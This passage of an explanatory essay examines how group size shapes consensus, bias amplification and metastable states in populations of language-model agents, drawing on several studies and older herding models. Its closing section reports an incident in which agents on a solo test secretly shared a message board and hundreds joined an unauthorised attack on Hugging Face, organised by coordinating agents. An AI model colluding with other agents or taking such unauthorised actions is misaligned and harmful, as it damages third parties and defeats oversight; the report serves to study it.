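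The researchers first compared the words that single agents preferred before any interaction with the words that 1,000 groups of 24 agents ended up using. Many groups amplified a preference their members already had. Others developed a strong preference although their members had none, and some settled on the word their members initially disfavoured. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". Groups of simple programmed agents with a fixed preference show only amplification.

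The researchers then varied the group size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 59.9 percent of groups of three, 72.0 percent of groups of ten, 98.1 percent of groups of a hundred and practically all groups of a thousand. Someone who ran only 20 groups of three would expect "African" to win about twelve times and "White" about eight, and might reasonably conclude that each word was equally likely to win.

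For every model and word pair, the word that won more often did so more reliably as the group grew, until every group that reached agreement chose it. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". So no single number of agents is "large enough" for this game, even with the rules and the prompt held fixed.

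Small groups can also be a poor guide to which word larger groups will favour. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". In a very small group, a word that gets ahead in the first few choices fills most memories within a few rounds, so the outcome largely reflects what agents prefer when their memories are empty. Agents in larger groups spend more time with both words in memory, so how they respond to a mixed memory matters more. This probably explains why the group's preference can reverse.

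### Two stable outcomes, one winner

The equation for very large populations in the naming-game study follows the share x of agents in each possible memory state. For state k, it is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term accounts for agents that leave state k as they interact and their memories change. The second accounts for agents that enter state k. It is the sum, over every pair of states i and j, of the chance that two such agents meet times the chance P that the agent in state i moves to state k. Each of the 1,365 memory states has its own equation of this form.

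Full agreement on either word is an equilibrium. The researchers calculated the eigenvalues at both equilibria and found that, for most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the strong word is stable or both are. Where both are stable, a local stability lemma also holds for the weak word, although large populations that start with empty memories never end up agreeing on it. A population reaches one or the other depending on where it starts and, in a small group, also on chance.

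In a simplified example, a population settles on word A if more than 45 percent of agents start with A, and on word B if fewer do. Each agent picks its first word by tossing a fair coin. Fewer than 45 percent start with A, so the population settles on B, in 38 percent of groups of ten, 14 percent of groups of a hundred and 0.07 percent of groups of a thousand. The agents behave the same way at all three sizes, and both outcomes are locally stable at each. Size matters only because the share starting with A tends to be closer to 50 percent in larger groups, which makes agreement on A almost certain in a group of a thousand.

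The eigenvalues also explain why large Llama populations often failed to agree on two word pairs. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so if nearly everyone uses one word, the few exceptions multiply and the population returns to a mixture. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is borderline, with an eigenvalue close to zero. Small Llama groups still reached consensus on both pairs, and the share of successful runs fell only beyond a certain group size. A small group can probably reach agreement by chance, and the run ends at that point, before the agreement can break down. A sandbox simulation would thus have recorded convergence to a state that a large population cannot sustain.

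Group size had the opposite effect in the Qwen groups that chose between "husband" and "wife". A few of the small groups never settled on a word, while the large ones reliably agreed on the strong word.

### Drift and selection

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) attributes agreement among agents that have no preference between labels to their communicating in single words. In the paper's model, each agent has a probability of using each label. A speaker draws one label according to its probabilities, and the listener's probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards always using that label.

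Suppose every agent is equally likely to say "Dog" or "Cat", and α is 0.2. One speaker says "Dog" by chance. The listener treats this as evidence, and its probability of saying "Dog" rises from 50 to 60 percent, so it is more likely to pass "Dog" on. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by chance alone. If agents shared their probabilities instead of a sampled word, they would all stay at 50 percent.

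Drift is slow in large populations. A single message moves the population's average by an amount proportional to α/N. These moves are equally likely to favour either label, so the variance of the average grows by about α²/N² per interaction, or α²/N per round of N interactions. Agreement therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to N/α². With two labels and α = 0.5, Tanaka's approximation gives about 51 rounds for eight agents to put 95 percent of their average probability on one label, and about 5,150 rounds for 800 agents.

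A slight bias affects large groups more than small ones. Suppose a bias h always multiplies the odds that an agent says "Cat" by e^h. The probability that "Cat" wins in a group of N agents is then approximately 1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α)). With h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, an undecided speaker says "Cat" 50.25 percent of the time, but "Cat" wins in 54 percent of groups of eight, 73 percent of groups of fifty and practically all groups of 800. Tanaka calls this outcome "selection". The change from drift to selection happens around N = α/h, which is 50 here. This size is smaller when messages contain several sampled labels, because they carry less noise, and larger when agents react more strongly to each message.

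Tanaka saw the same change with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800. A bias that decides the outcome for 800 agents may be very hard to detect by testing a single agent. For example, it takes roughly 150,000 answers to tell whether an agent picks one option 50.25 percent of the time rather than 50 percent.

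The evidence for the predicted speed of drift is weaker. Tanaka tested it on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 with three made-up labels and 2 to 32 agents. The number of interactions until consensus grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, as predicted. But each data point combines only five runs of 30 rounds, and the averages exclude runs that had not reached consensus by the end. Excluding these slower runs would tend to shorten the measured times, especially in the larger groups.

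In the naming game with rewards, the typical time to consensus grew much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of N. Agents favour the word that dominates their memories, so a small lead grows by itself. If a chance lead of 1/√N doubles every round, it becomes large after about three rounds among 100 agents and about seven among 10,000. With neutral agents, the same increase from 100 to 10,000 would multiply the number of rounds by a hundred, so how long a study must run depends on the kind of agent as well as on N.

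Tanaka's formula explains why outcomes become more certain as groups grow, but it cannot produce the reversal in the Llama groups, because it assumes a constant bias, which favours the same label at every group size. The reversal requires agents whose preference depends on what they remember.

### Longer lists of peers

Agents in the naming game see the same amount of text whatever the population size, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied agents that see everyone's opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a list of all the others and their current opinions, "k" or "z", and replies with the opinion it wants to support. Agents have no memory, groups start evenly divided, and the researchers swapped the two names at random to cancel any preference for a letter. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the group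 sizes they reached are out of date, but how they failed is still instructive.

Let m be the difference between the shares supporting the two opinions, which runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks at random. At β = 1, it joins a 60 percent majority about 60 percent of the time, so it roughly reproduces the division it sees. A majority strengthens itself only when β is above 1.

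Even then, a lasting majority need not be unanimous. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N contains about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. A group easily reaches unanimity only if this number is below one, which requires β to exceed ½ ln N.

| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Share of the lasting majority in a large group | Largest group that easily becomes unanimous |
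|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | no lasting majority | none |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | about 20 |
| 1.9 | 68% | 97% | about 45 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | about 400 |

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous within ten rounds in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, β fell as the list of peers grew, dropping below the level needed for unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The timing results for the largest groups come from very few runs: three at 500 agents and one at 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

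De Marzo and colleagues also let groups split whenever they failed to agree. A group of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly over ten rounds, but one resulting group of 25 soon became unanimous.

A mean-field limit requires that agents' responses not change with group size N. If β falls as N grows, this condition is violated, so researchers have to measure the response curve again at each size.

### The ability to count the list

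Itkin repeated the measurement in 2026 with the same prompt and six models, most of them newer. Long lists caused trouble only when the majority was narrow. List length made no difference when one opinion had 75 percent support. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 picked out even narrow majorities perfectly at every size, and a DeepSeek model had a steady β of about 1.9. Itkin therefore reports no critical group size for these three. He estimates critical sizes of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 each for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

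Itkin's figure for GPT-4o is more than ten times the earlier one, partly because he uses a different threshold. He tests whether β stays above 1, which is enough for a majority to last, while De Marzo and colleagues test whether the group can become unanimous. By their standard, the DeepSeek model would also have a critical size, at about 45 agents, and a very large DeepSeek population would always have close to 3 percent of its members disagreeing with the majority. That may be enough coordination for a popularity ranking, but not for a protocol that fails if any agent deviates. Itkin also warns that his method overestimates β in small groups, and he does not claim to match the earlier sizes.

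To find the cause of the decline, Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt. The model's β then stayed at the top of the measurable range at every size, and the critical size disappeared. He concludes that the limit comes from how the model reads the list, not from the dynamics of opinion.

Two other results complicate this explanation. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline with N. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major decline in simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. GPT-4o could apparently find the majority when asked to, but did so less reliably when asked which opinion to support. Whichever explanation is right, adding one sentence to the prompt removed the critical size, so the critical size depends on the prompt as well as the model.

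Tests on small groups would also have ranked the models misleadingly. GPT-4o's β of about 7 was far above DeepSeek's 1.9, but GPT-4o was the one that eventually lost the ability to sustain a majority. The outcome depended on whether β kept falling as N grew, which a test at one size cannot measure.

### The Flag Game

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) introduced a task that, unlike those in the experiments above, has a correct answer. A group has to identify a hidden national flag from a list of 28, and each agent sees only one sixteenth of the image. In the version used to study group size, one agent at a time tells another which country it suspects and gives a one-sentence reason. The listener keeps the last eight messages it has received.

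Pavlova and Tanaka ran groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents, with 40 random seeds per size. Accuracy, the average share of agents that named the right country at the end, peaked in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones. Thomson Reuters reports that the researchers had expected it to rise with group size and then level off.

Groups of different sizes also failed in different ways. The table shows how runs ended. Its ranges cover different cut-offs for agreement (75 to 100 percent of agents) and for a sizeable camp (15 to 35 percent). In the remaining runs, the answers were more scattered.

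| Agents | Agreement on the right country | Agreement on a wrong country | Split between sizeable camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

The firmest result here is that wrong agreement disappeared. The percentages correspond to 38 runs at most group sizes and 37 at the largest, so wrong agreement fell from at least ten of 38 runs to none of 37, a drop that chance can hardly explain. Right agreement fell from 19 or 20 runs with 16 agents to 14 or 15 with 128, which could easily be due to chance. Average accuracy is a finer measure than a count of agreements, but it comes from the same small number of runs, so the exact group size at which it peaks is uncertain.

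Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change by the evidence a group of a given size is likely to see. Some crops clearly point to the true country, some seem to point clearly to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear evidence mostly keep their opinion, and the others copy what they hear. In one of the paper's examples, 29 percent of crops favour the true country, 16 percent favour the rival and 55 percent are ambiguous. In a group of four, there is then a 25 percent chance that no agent has clear evidence for the true country. Such a group may agree on the wrong country because its only clear evidence is misleading, or because agents with ambiguous crops copy one another's guesses, as in memetic drift.

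Larger groups are more likely to have evidence for both the correct country and its rival. Both kinds are present in 34 percent of groups of four, 93 percent of groups of 16 and practically all groups of 64. When both are present, the split lasts because neither camp can convert the other's committed members. In the average equation, full agreement on either country is then no longer an equilibrium, and the population moves to a stable mixture. A lemma showing that agreement is stable in groups without committed rivals would be correct but would not apply to most large groups.

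This explains the splits better than it explains the fall in accuracy. If ambiguous agents copy without favouring either country, the expected share of correct answers in the example rises slightly with size, from 64 percent with four agents to 65 percent in large groups. Pavlova and Tanaka state that the spread of evidence alone does not produce a peak. Their model produces a peak only when they use the mix of evidence measured in each run, and it is then at 32 agents instead of 16. They also chose two of the model's settings because the results resembled the experiment. Limited time may also have contributed. Every group had the same maximum number of interactions per agent, so some of the large groups that ended divided might have agreed later.

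Large groups may correct their errors less well than small ones. In both group sizes they compared, Pavlova and Tanaka gave one eighth of the agents a crop of Germany's flag that reliably identifies the country. After ten rounds, this had raised accuracy by 40 percentage points with eight agents, but by only about 17 points with 128. The comparison uses one flag and ten runs.

Whether the larger groups did worse depends on how the group's answer is used. If 60 percent of agents name the right country and 40 percent name the same wrong one, the agents' average accuracy is only 60 percent, but a majority vote gives the right answer. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split may be less dangerous than agreement on a falsehood, because a group that agrees "has nothing left with which to correct itself". An overseer can also learn from a split that the evidence conflicts, but a unanimous wrong answer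 gives no such sign.

The peak at 16 agents has been generalized further than the experiment supports. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's announcement, Shaw notes that the number is specific to the task, the model and the way the agents communicate, but also advises companies to use the performance threshold as a benchmark. Changing the wording of the prompt can matter as much as changing the group size. In a version where eight agents all saw one another's answers, instructions to take those answers more seriously raised accuracy from 54 to 81 percent. In one-to-one exchanges, the same kind of instruction helped only up to a point. A different prompt could therefore move the peak to another group size or eliminate it.

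### Mixed groups, richer messages and newer models

Each group in these size experiments consisted of copies of a single model. The Flag Game also tested mixed groups, but only with eight agents. When all agents saw one another's answers, the best groups combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate when they saw a crop alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o usually named a country whose flag fitted the crop, while GPT-5.4 more often named one whose flag did not. Adding agents that use a different model may therefore help a group in a way that adding more copies of the same model does not.

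The result could also change if all the agents ran a different model. Pavlova and Tanaka showed agents a crop that fits only one country, along with messages naming another. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept relying on the crop, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped doing so as the contrary messages accumulated. The explanation for lasting splits requires agents that hold on to clear evidence, so a large group of Haiku agents might well agree on a wrong country where GPT-4o agents would split. The published results on group size cover only GPT-4o.

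Real agents exchange more than single words. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* includes a version of the naming game in which agents give short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences still grew stronger with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version, because its higher cost limited them to smaller groups and fewer runs. They found similar patterns with other memory lengths, payoffs and temperatures (a setting for how random a model's answers are). However, to avoid triggering the model's safety training, their prompt asks it to predict what "Player 1" will do, and an agent acting on its own behalf might choose differently.

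Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in all of these studies. The newest models Itkin tested had no trouble with long lists, which shows how quickly a particular limit can become obsolete. Better reading of long lists would not remove the other effects, because random choices average out in large groups however capable the agents are, and more agents still collect more misleading evidence along with the good. Researchers would have to measure the group sizes at which these effects matter again for each new model.

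## How long a collective state lasts as the population grows

Chance can eventually carry any finite population away from an equilibrium that is stable in the average equation, so the useful question for a real population is how long a state lasts. Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts very long but not forever. Its lifetime can grow enormously with the population size N, but some collective states occur only in small groups.

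### The barrier between two agreed states

Suppose agents follow the majority according to the curve from the opinion experiments, P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the margin between the shares of the two opinions. With β = 1.5, the population spends most of its time near one of two states where about 93 percent of agents hold the same opinion (a margin of 0.86).

To change sides, the population has to pass through an even split. On the way there, the next change is always more likely to enlarge the majority than to shrink it. At margin m, it is more likely by a factor of e^(2βm)(1−m)/(1+m), which is 1.5 at a margin of 0.5. A hundred agents need 43 net changes to get from the agreed state to an even split. The factors for these changes average about 1.31, and their product is roughly 100,000.

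For N agents the product is e^(bN), where b is the barrier per agent:

b = −½[βm*² + ln(1 − m*²)].

The population settles at the margin m*, the positive solution of m* = tanh(βm*). For β = 1.5, the barrier b is 0.115, so the escape time contains a factor of about 3 for 10 agents, 300 for 50 and 10 billion for 200. The barrier depends strongly on β, rising from 0.024 at β = 1.2 to 0.81 at β = 3.

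Agents may also lean towards one opinion. A bias h changes the rule to P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1], as if each agent saw a margin larger by h. The table gives the average number of rounds (N choices each) until the population reaches the opposite state, for β = 1.5.

| Agents | No bias, leaving either state | Bias of 0.05, leaving the disfavoured state | Bias of 0.05, leaving the favoured state |
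|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 150 |
| 50 | 7,000 | 400 | 270,000 |
| 200 | 200 billion | 2 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Suppose a researcher starts ten biased agents in the disfavoured state and watches them for 100 rounds. About 18 of 20 such groups would recover, and the researcher might conclude that the system corrects itself. With 200 agents of the same kind, fewer than one group in 20,000 would recover in that time. A large population also keeps a useful convention for longer than a small one.

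The calculation of these lifetimes assumes that errors are independent. A shared shock, such as an update to the model that all the agents run on, is as likely in a large population as in a small one, so it limits how long the state can last. The calculation also holds β fixed, although for some older models β fell as the list of peers grew.

### Populations that keep a disfavoured opinion

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked for such states in groups of 50 language-model agents. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, but a few were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". The procedure was the same as in the earlier experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in which agents see everyone's opinions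 but have no memory.

For almost all models and pairs, the replies followed the curve with a majority force β and a bias h. The curve predicts whether a disfavoured state can last. It can if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. Agents that conform more strongly can therefore get stuck on opinions that they dislike more. Plotting every pair by its β and h gives a phase diagram, a map of the conditions under which each kind of outcome occurs. More than 60 percent of the pairs fell in the region with a lasting disfavoured state for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

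To test the map, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups per pair. Each group started with about 95 percent of its agents holding the disfavoured opinion (a margin of 0.9). Groups inside the predicted region mostly stayed where they were, and groups outside it returned to the opinion their members leaned towards. This is good evidence for the theory because the test used whole groups to check a curve derived from single replies.

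Another experiment temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. For one pair inside the region, adding 35 such agents to the 50 ordinary ones moved the ordinary agents to the disfavoured opinion, which they kept after the 35 had left. For a pair outside the region, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 temporary agents had been added. The agents had no memory in either case, so the lasting change in the first group was maintained by the agents' current opinions alone.

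The paper calls these outcomes misalignment, meaning that the group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start. The term describes the group's dynamics and doesn't imply that the opinion is harmful, so it applies to opinions about cats and dogs as well as politics.

The abstract also says that adversarial agents can "irreversibly shift" a population, but "irreversibly" is too strong for 50 agents near the edge of the region. With β = 1.5 and a bias of 0.05, such a group would return by itself after about 400 rounds on average. Researchers would need a much longer run than that to tell a permanent state from a metastable one.

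All the main results come from groups of 50 agents. In a supplementary check, De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of three models on three pairs, using lists for 20 to 500 agents. As the number of agents, N, increased, the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. Both changes would make a disfavoured state last longer, in addition to the direct effect of N. But the check measured only single replies. De Marzo and colleagues inferred the exponential growth of lifetimes from the fitted curve and did not time how long groups of different sizes stayed in a disfavoured state.

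Changing the wording of the prompt moved some pairs near the region's boundary to the other side. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so agents that reason more before answering may have a different β.

### Swings that only small groups show

In other systems, agreement disappears as the population grows. The best-known example is a model that the economist Alan Kirman published in 1993 to explain why an ant colony with two identical food sources mostly uses one and occasionally switches to the other. In the model, an ant sometimes switches spontaneously, and sometimes another ant recruits it. Mathematicians studied nearly the same process under the name "noisy voter model", where "noise" means spontaneous changes of opinion.

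Let each agent switch spontaneously at rate a, and copy others at rate c times the share of agents on the other side. If z is the share on one side, its average rate of change is

(1−z)(a + cz) − z(a + c(1−z)) = a(1−2z).

In the average equation, the copying terms cancel because, on average, as many agents copy in one direction as in the other. This leaves only a weak pull towards an even split, so the equation has a single equilibrium at one half, however much the agents copy.

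In a small group, however, copying produces random swings that overpower the pull. Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, give the long-run distribution of z, which is proportional to [z(1−z)]^(ε−1) with ε = aN/c. If ε is below 1, the group is usually close to agreement on one side or the other. If ε is above 1, it is usually close to an even split. The critical group size is therefore

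N = c/a.

When copying is a hundred times as fast as spontaneous change, the critical size is 100 agents. The standard deviation of z is then 0.46 for ten agents, close to its maximum, and 0.04 for ten thousand. A simulation of ten agents would show near-agreement most of the time, which a researcher could easily mistake for two stable equilibria. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the transition as a finite-size phenomenon that vanishes in an infinite population.

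The formula assumes that any agent can meet any other. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) finds that the pattern of links between agents shifts the critical noise level, which still approaches zero as N grows. With more than two options, no population size makes the distribution exactly flat, so *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (2019) uses two population sizes instead of one to mark the transition.

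A small change in how agents copy removes the dependence on N. If an agent adopts the other opinion only when two randomly chosen agents both hold it, the copying rate depends on the square of that opinion's share of the population. The majority opinion then gains more agents through copying than it loses. *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model* (2018) finds that when the rate depends on the share raised to a power α above 1, agreement survives in a large population as long as a/c is below 2^(−α)(α−1). For α = 2, this limit is one quarter at any large N. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) also obtains a lasting transition by making agents less likely to change the longer they have held an opinion.

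Language-model agents with β above 1 resemble the agents that need two examples, since they amplify the majority they see. Agents that copy the last opinion they heard are closer to Kirman's ants. Ten agents of either kind may look equally united, so researchers have to measure how the agents respond to majorities of different sizes before they can predict whether a larger N will make the collective state last longer or shorter.

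### Market models that worked only at some sizes

Economists ran into this problem when they used herding to explain financial markets. Real prices go through calm and turbulent periods, and large moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Simulations reproduced both features with traders who switched between trading on an asset's underlying value (fundamentalists) and following price trends (chartists). A burst of turbulence occurred when many traders became chartists at once.

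*Finite-size effects in Monte Carlo simulations of two stock market models* (Egenter, Lux and Stauffer, 1999) varied the number of investors in two prominent models. As that number went to infinity, some quantities began to oscillate almost periodically, which does not happen in real markets. A later review, *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, reports that in one of them, the Lux–Marchesi model, fluctuations weaken and finally disappear as the number of traders, N, rises, leaving normally distributed returns. This surprised the reviewers because total demand in that model grows with N, which might be expected to make prices fluctuate more. They conclude that most such models lose their interesting dynamics when N is realistically large. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* describes a different kind of market model, whose realistic fluctuations disappear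 abruptly as the system grows.

One response was to accept the small number. As *Imitation and contrarian behavior* recounts, Stauffer argued that if the models are right, a hundred or so large investors must matter far more than millions of small ones. Another response, used in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008), was to make each trader's rate of spontaneous switching proportional to 1/N, which keeps ε fixed. In simulations of one million time steps, the market switched states often with 50 traders, occasionally with 500, and stayed stuck in one state with 5,000. The paper's formula gives average waits between switches of about 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million steps for these three sizes. Lifetimes in this model grow in proportion to N, not exponentially, because no barrier separates the two states.

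Alfarano and Milaković trace the fading of the swings to the number of neighbours that can influence a trader. If this number stays the same as traders join, the swings fade. If it grows in proportion to N, and each neighbour keeps the same influence, ε stays constant and the swings remain. *Switching Rates and the Asymptotic Behavior of Herding Models* (Irle, Kauschke and colleagues, 2010) proves the corresponding limits. As N grows, the share of each group approaches a deterministic equation in the ordinary model, but a process that stays random in the version with growing influence. With 100 traders, that version requires on the order of 10,000 switches per unit of time, rather than the ordinary model's 100.

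Whether an AI agent receives more influence as the population grows depends on its software. An agent that reads ten messages per round receives the same amount in a population of any size, but one that reacts separately to every message in an open channel receives more as others join. Swings seen in a small test of such agents could therefore persist in a large system of them.

### The order of limits

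What a large population does "in the long run" can depend on whether the number of agents or the time goes to infinity first. In the table of escape times, a group of ten biased agents spends about 20 percent of a very long run in the disfavoured state. A group of 50 spends 0.15 percent of the run there, and a group of 200 spends less than one part in a hundred billion. If time goes to infinity first, a large population is therefore almost certain to be in the favoured state.

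But the larger a population is, the longer it takes to leave the disfavoured state if it starts there. A thousand of these agents, choosing once a minute, would need more than 10²⁰ years. If N goes to infinity first, the population never leaves within any fixed time. Both orders of taking the limits are mathematically correct, but only taking N to infinity first has practical meaning for a population of a thousand.

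Game theorists made the long run central in 1993, in papers by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young. They kept the population finite, let agents occasionally change strategy at random (a mutation), and calculated the share of time the population spends in each state over an infinite run. They then let the mutation rate go to zero. A state that keeps a positive share of the time in this limit is stochastically stable. This method can select one equilibrium when several meet an ordinary stability condition, but it does not show how long a population takes to get there.

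*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies both approaches to AI agents that run farms. The farms grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and their own expansion. Farms that invest more in expansion win more new farms, which inherit their principles, so giving beer to humans puts a farm at a disadvantage. "Norm enforcers" give a share s of their beer to humans and refuse to trade with any farm that does not follow the same rules.

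In an infinite population, a state with only norm enforcers is stable, because the few farms that deviate find almost nobody to trade with. In a finite population with rare mutations, Chassang proves that one selfish farm takes over a population of enforcers with probability (2−s)^(−(N−1)), and one enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability [(1−s)/(2−s)]^(N−1). The proof assumes that one farm is replaced at a time and that mutations are equally likely in both directions. If enforcers give away half their beer, the formulas give these values:

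| Farms | One selfish farm takes over | One enforcer takes over | Long-run share of enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 69 trillion | 0.0000002% |
| 100 | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁷ | practically zero |

Enforcement lasts longer in a larger population, but its long-run share falls to almost nothing because returning to enforcement becomes even less likely than leaving it. Large populations of enforcers are extremely durable under rare mutations, although they look fragile from the last column alone.

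Chassang uses the result to help explain why sharing collapsed in simulations with language-model agents. Those simulations had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, so the rare takeover in the table cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is how often principles changed. Each round, every farm had a 25 percent chance of having the model rewrite one of its principles from scratch, and Chassang notes that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In the two-type model, selfish farms have the advantage once they exceed a third of the population. Steady rewriting can push them past that point without a rare chance event, and adding farms does not prevent this.

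### An exact calculation for thirty farms

Chassang checks the theory with a third type, altruists who share but trade with everyone, by calculating the long-run distribution exactly for N = 30 farms. The three types can form only 496 combinations, so a computer can solve for the share of time the population spends in each. Twelve farms are replaced at every step, and the mutation rate ranges from 0.1 down to 0.001. At the lowest rates, norm enforcement has little weight in the long-run distribution. A "pragmatic" version does much better. Its farms refuse to trade with other types only when pragmatic farms make up at least half the population, and they share with humans only when they make up more than 85 percent.

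The two-type formulas suggest that this is because pragmatic farms do no worse than selfish ones while they are a minority. A single pragmatic farm therefore takes over a selfish population of 30 with a probability of about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 69 trillion for a single norm enforcer. Chassang also proves that, with two types, pragmatic enforcers make up the whole population at least half the time at every N, in the limit of rare mutations and if the thresholds meet certain conditions.

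The calculation for thirty farms has no sampling error, but it covers only one population size, one set of thresholds and one pattern of mutations, so it does not show how the three-type result changes with N. It gives a long-run share but not how many steps a population would take to approach it. The language-model simulations also used a single size, 100 farms, so they do not show the effect of population size either. Over ten runs, humans received 33.0 percent of the beer under pragmatic enforcement and 26.7 percent under norm enforcement, and the share declined over time in both. Repeating the simulations with 30 and 300 farms would help to identify the cause of the decline. If rare chance takeovers cause it, the decline should take far longer with 300 farms than with 30. If steady rewriting causes it, the share should fall at about the same speed in both.

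## Rare agents and unequal influence

An average equation treats agents as interchangeable, but in some populations a few agents affect the outcome far more than the rest. A small sandbox simulation will usually contain none of them. If 1 percent of agents play a decisive role, ten agents drawn at random include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. Raising that probability to 95 percent takes about 300 agents. If the outcome depends on two different roles, each played by 1 percent of agents, the probability that a group includes both is 0.8 percent for ten agents and 90 percent for 300.

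Running more small groups only partly helps. Among 20 groups of ten, about two would contain a decisive agent, which would make up a tenth of its group, whereas such agents make up a hundredth of the large population. They would have no influence in the other 18 runs and probably too much in these two, so no run would resemble the large population.

Identical copies of a model can also end up in different roles, because they get different tasks, start at different times and read different messages. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a useful discovery during a run, and tells the others if it does. At least one agent makes the discovery in about 1 percent of runs with ten agents, and in about 70 percent of runs with 1,200. The average ability of ten agents is therefore a poor guide to what a large population can do, since that can depend on a discovery by a single lucky agent.

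### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to share a message board, and many of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attackers.

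*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) gives exact figures from the timeline of individual agents published with that report. Of the 1,206 agents on the board, 684 attacked, or 57 percent. The investigators' figure of over 90 percent is higher because it covers only the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace. Of the 502 agents whose runs ended before the main surge was under way, 66 took part, compared with 618 of the other 704.

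Individual agents made the discoveries that the attack relied on, and the investigators name the agents behind the main ones. Graber sorts the participants into about a dozen that made the discoveries or directed others, around a hundred that reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 that used them. The dozen is his reading of the report, not the investigators' count. If it is about right, a random sample of ten agents from the board would include one of the dozen about one time in ten.

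About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so these roles did not come from different models. The agent that started the board and the one that became its busiest coordinator had the same task, but the coordinator arrived some ten hours later with a much larger budget and took over its predecessor's notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent.

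The investigators had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and the AI agents they used to read most of it made errors that took some time to catch. The rough counts are therefore more reliable than the details of who influenced whom. At the end of the attack, activity fell sharply after all the main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop doesn't show how much influence the coordinators had.

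### What a mean-field game could and could not reproduce

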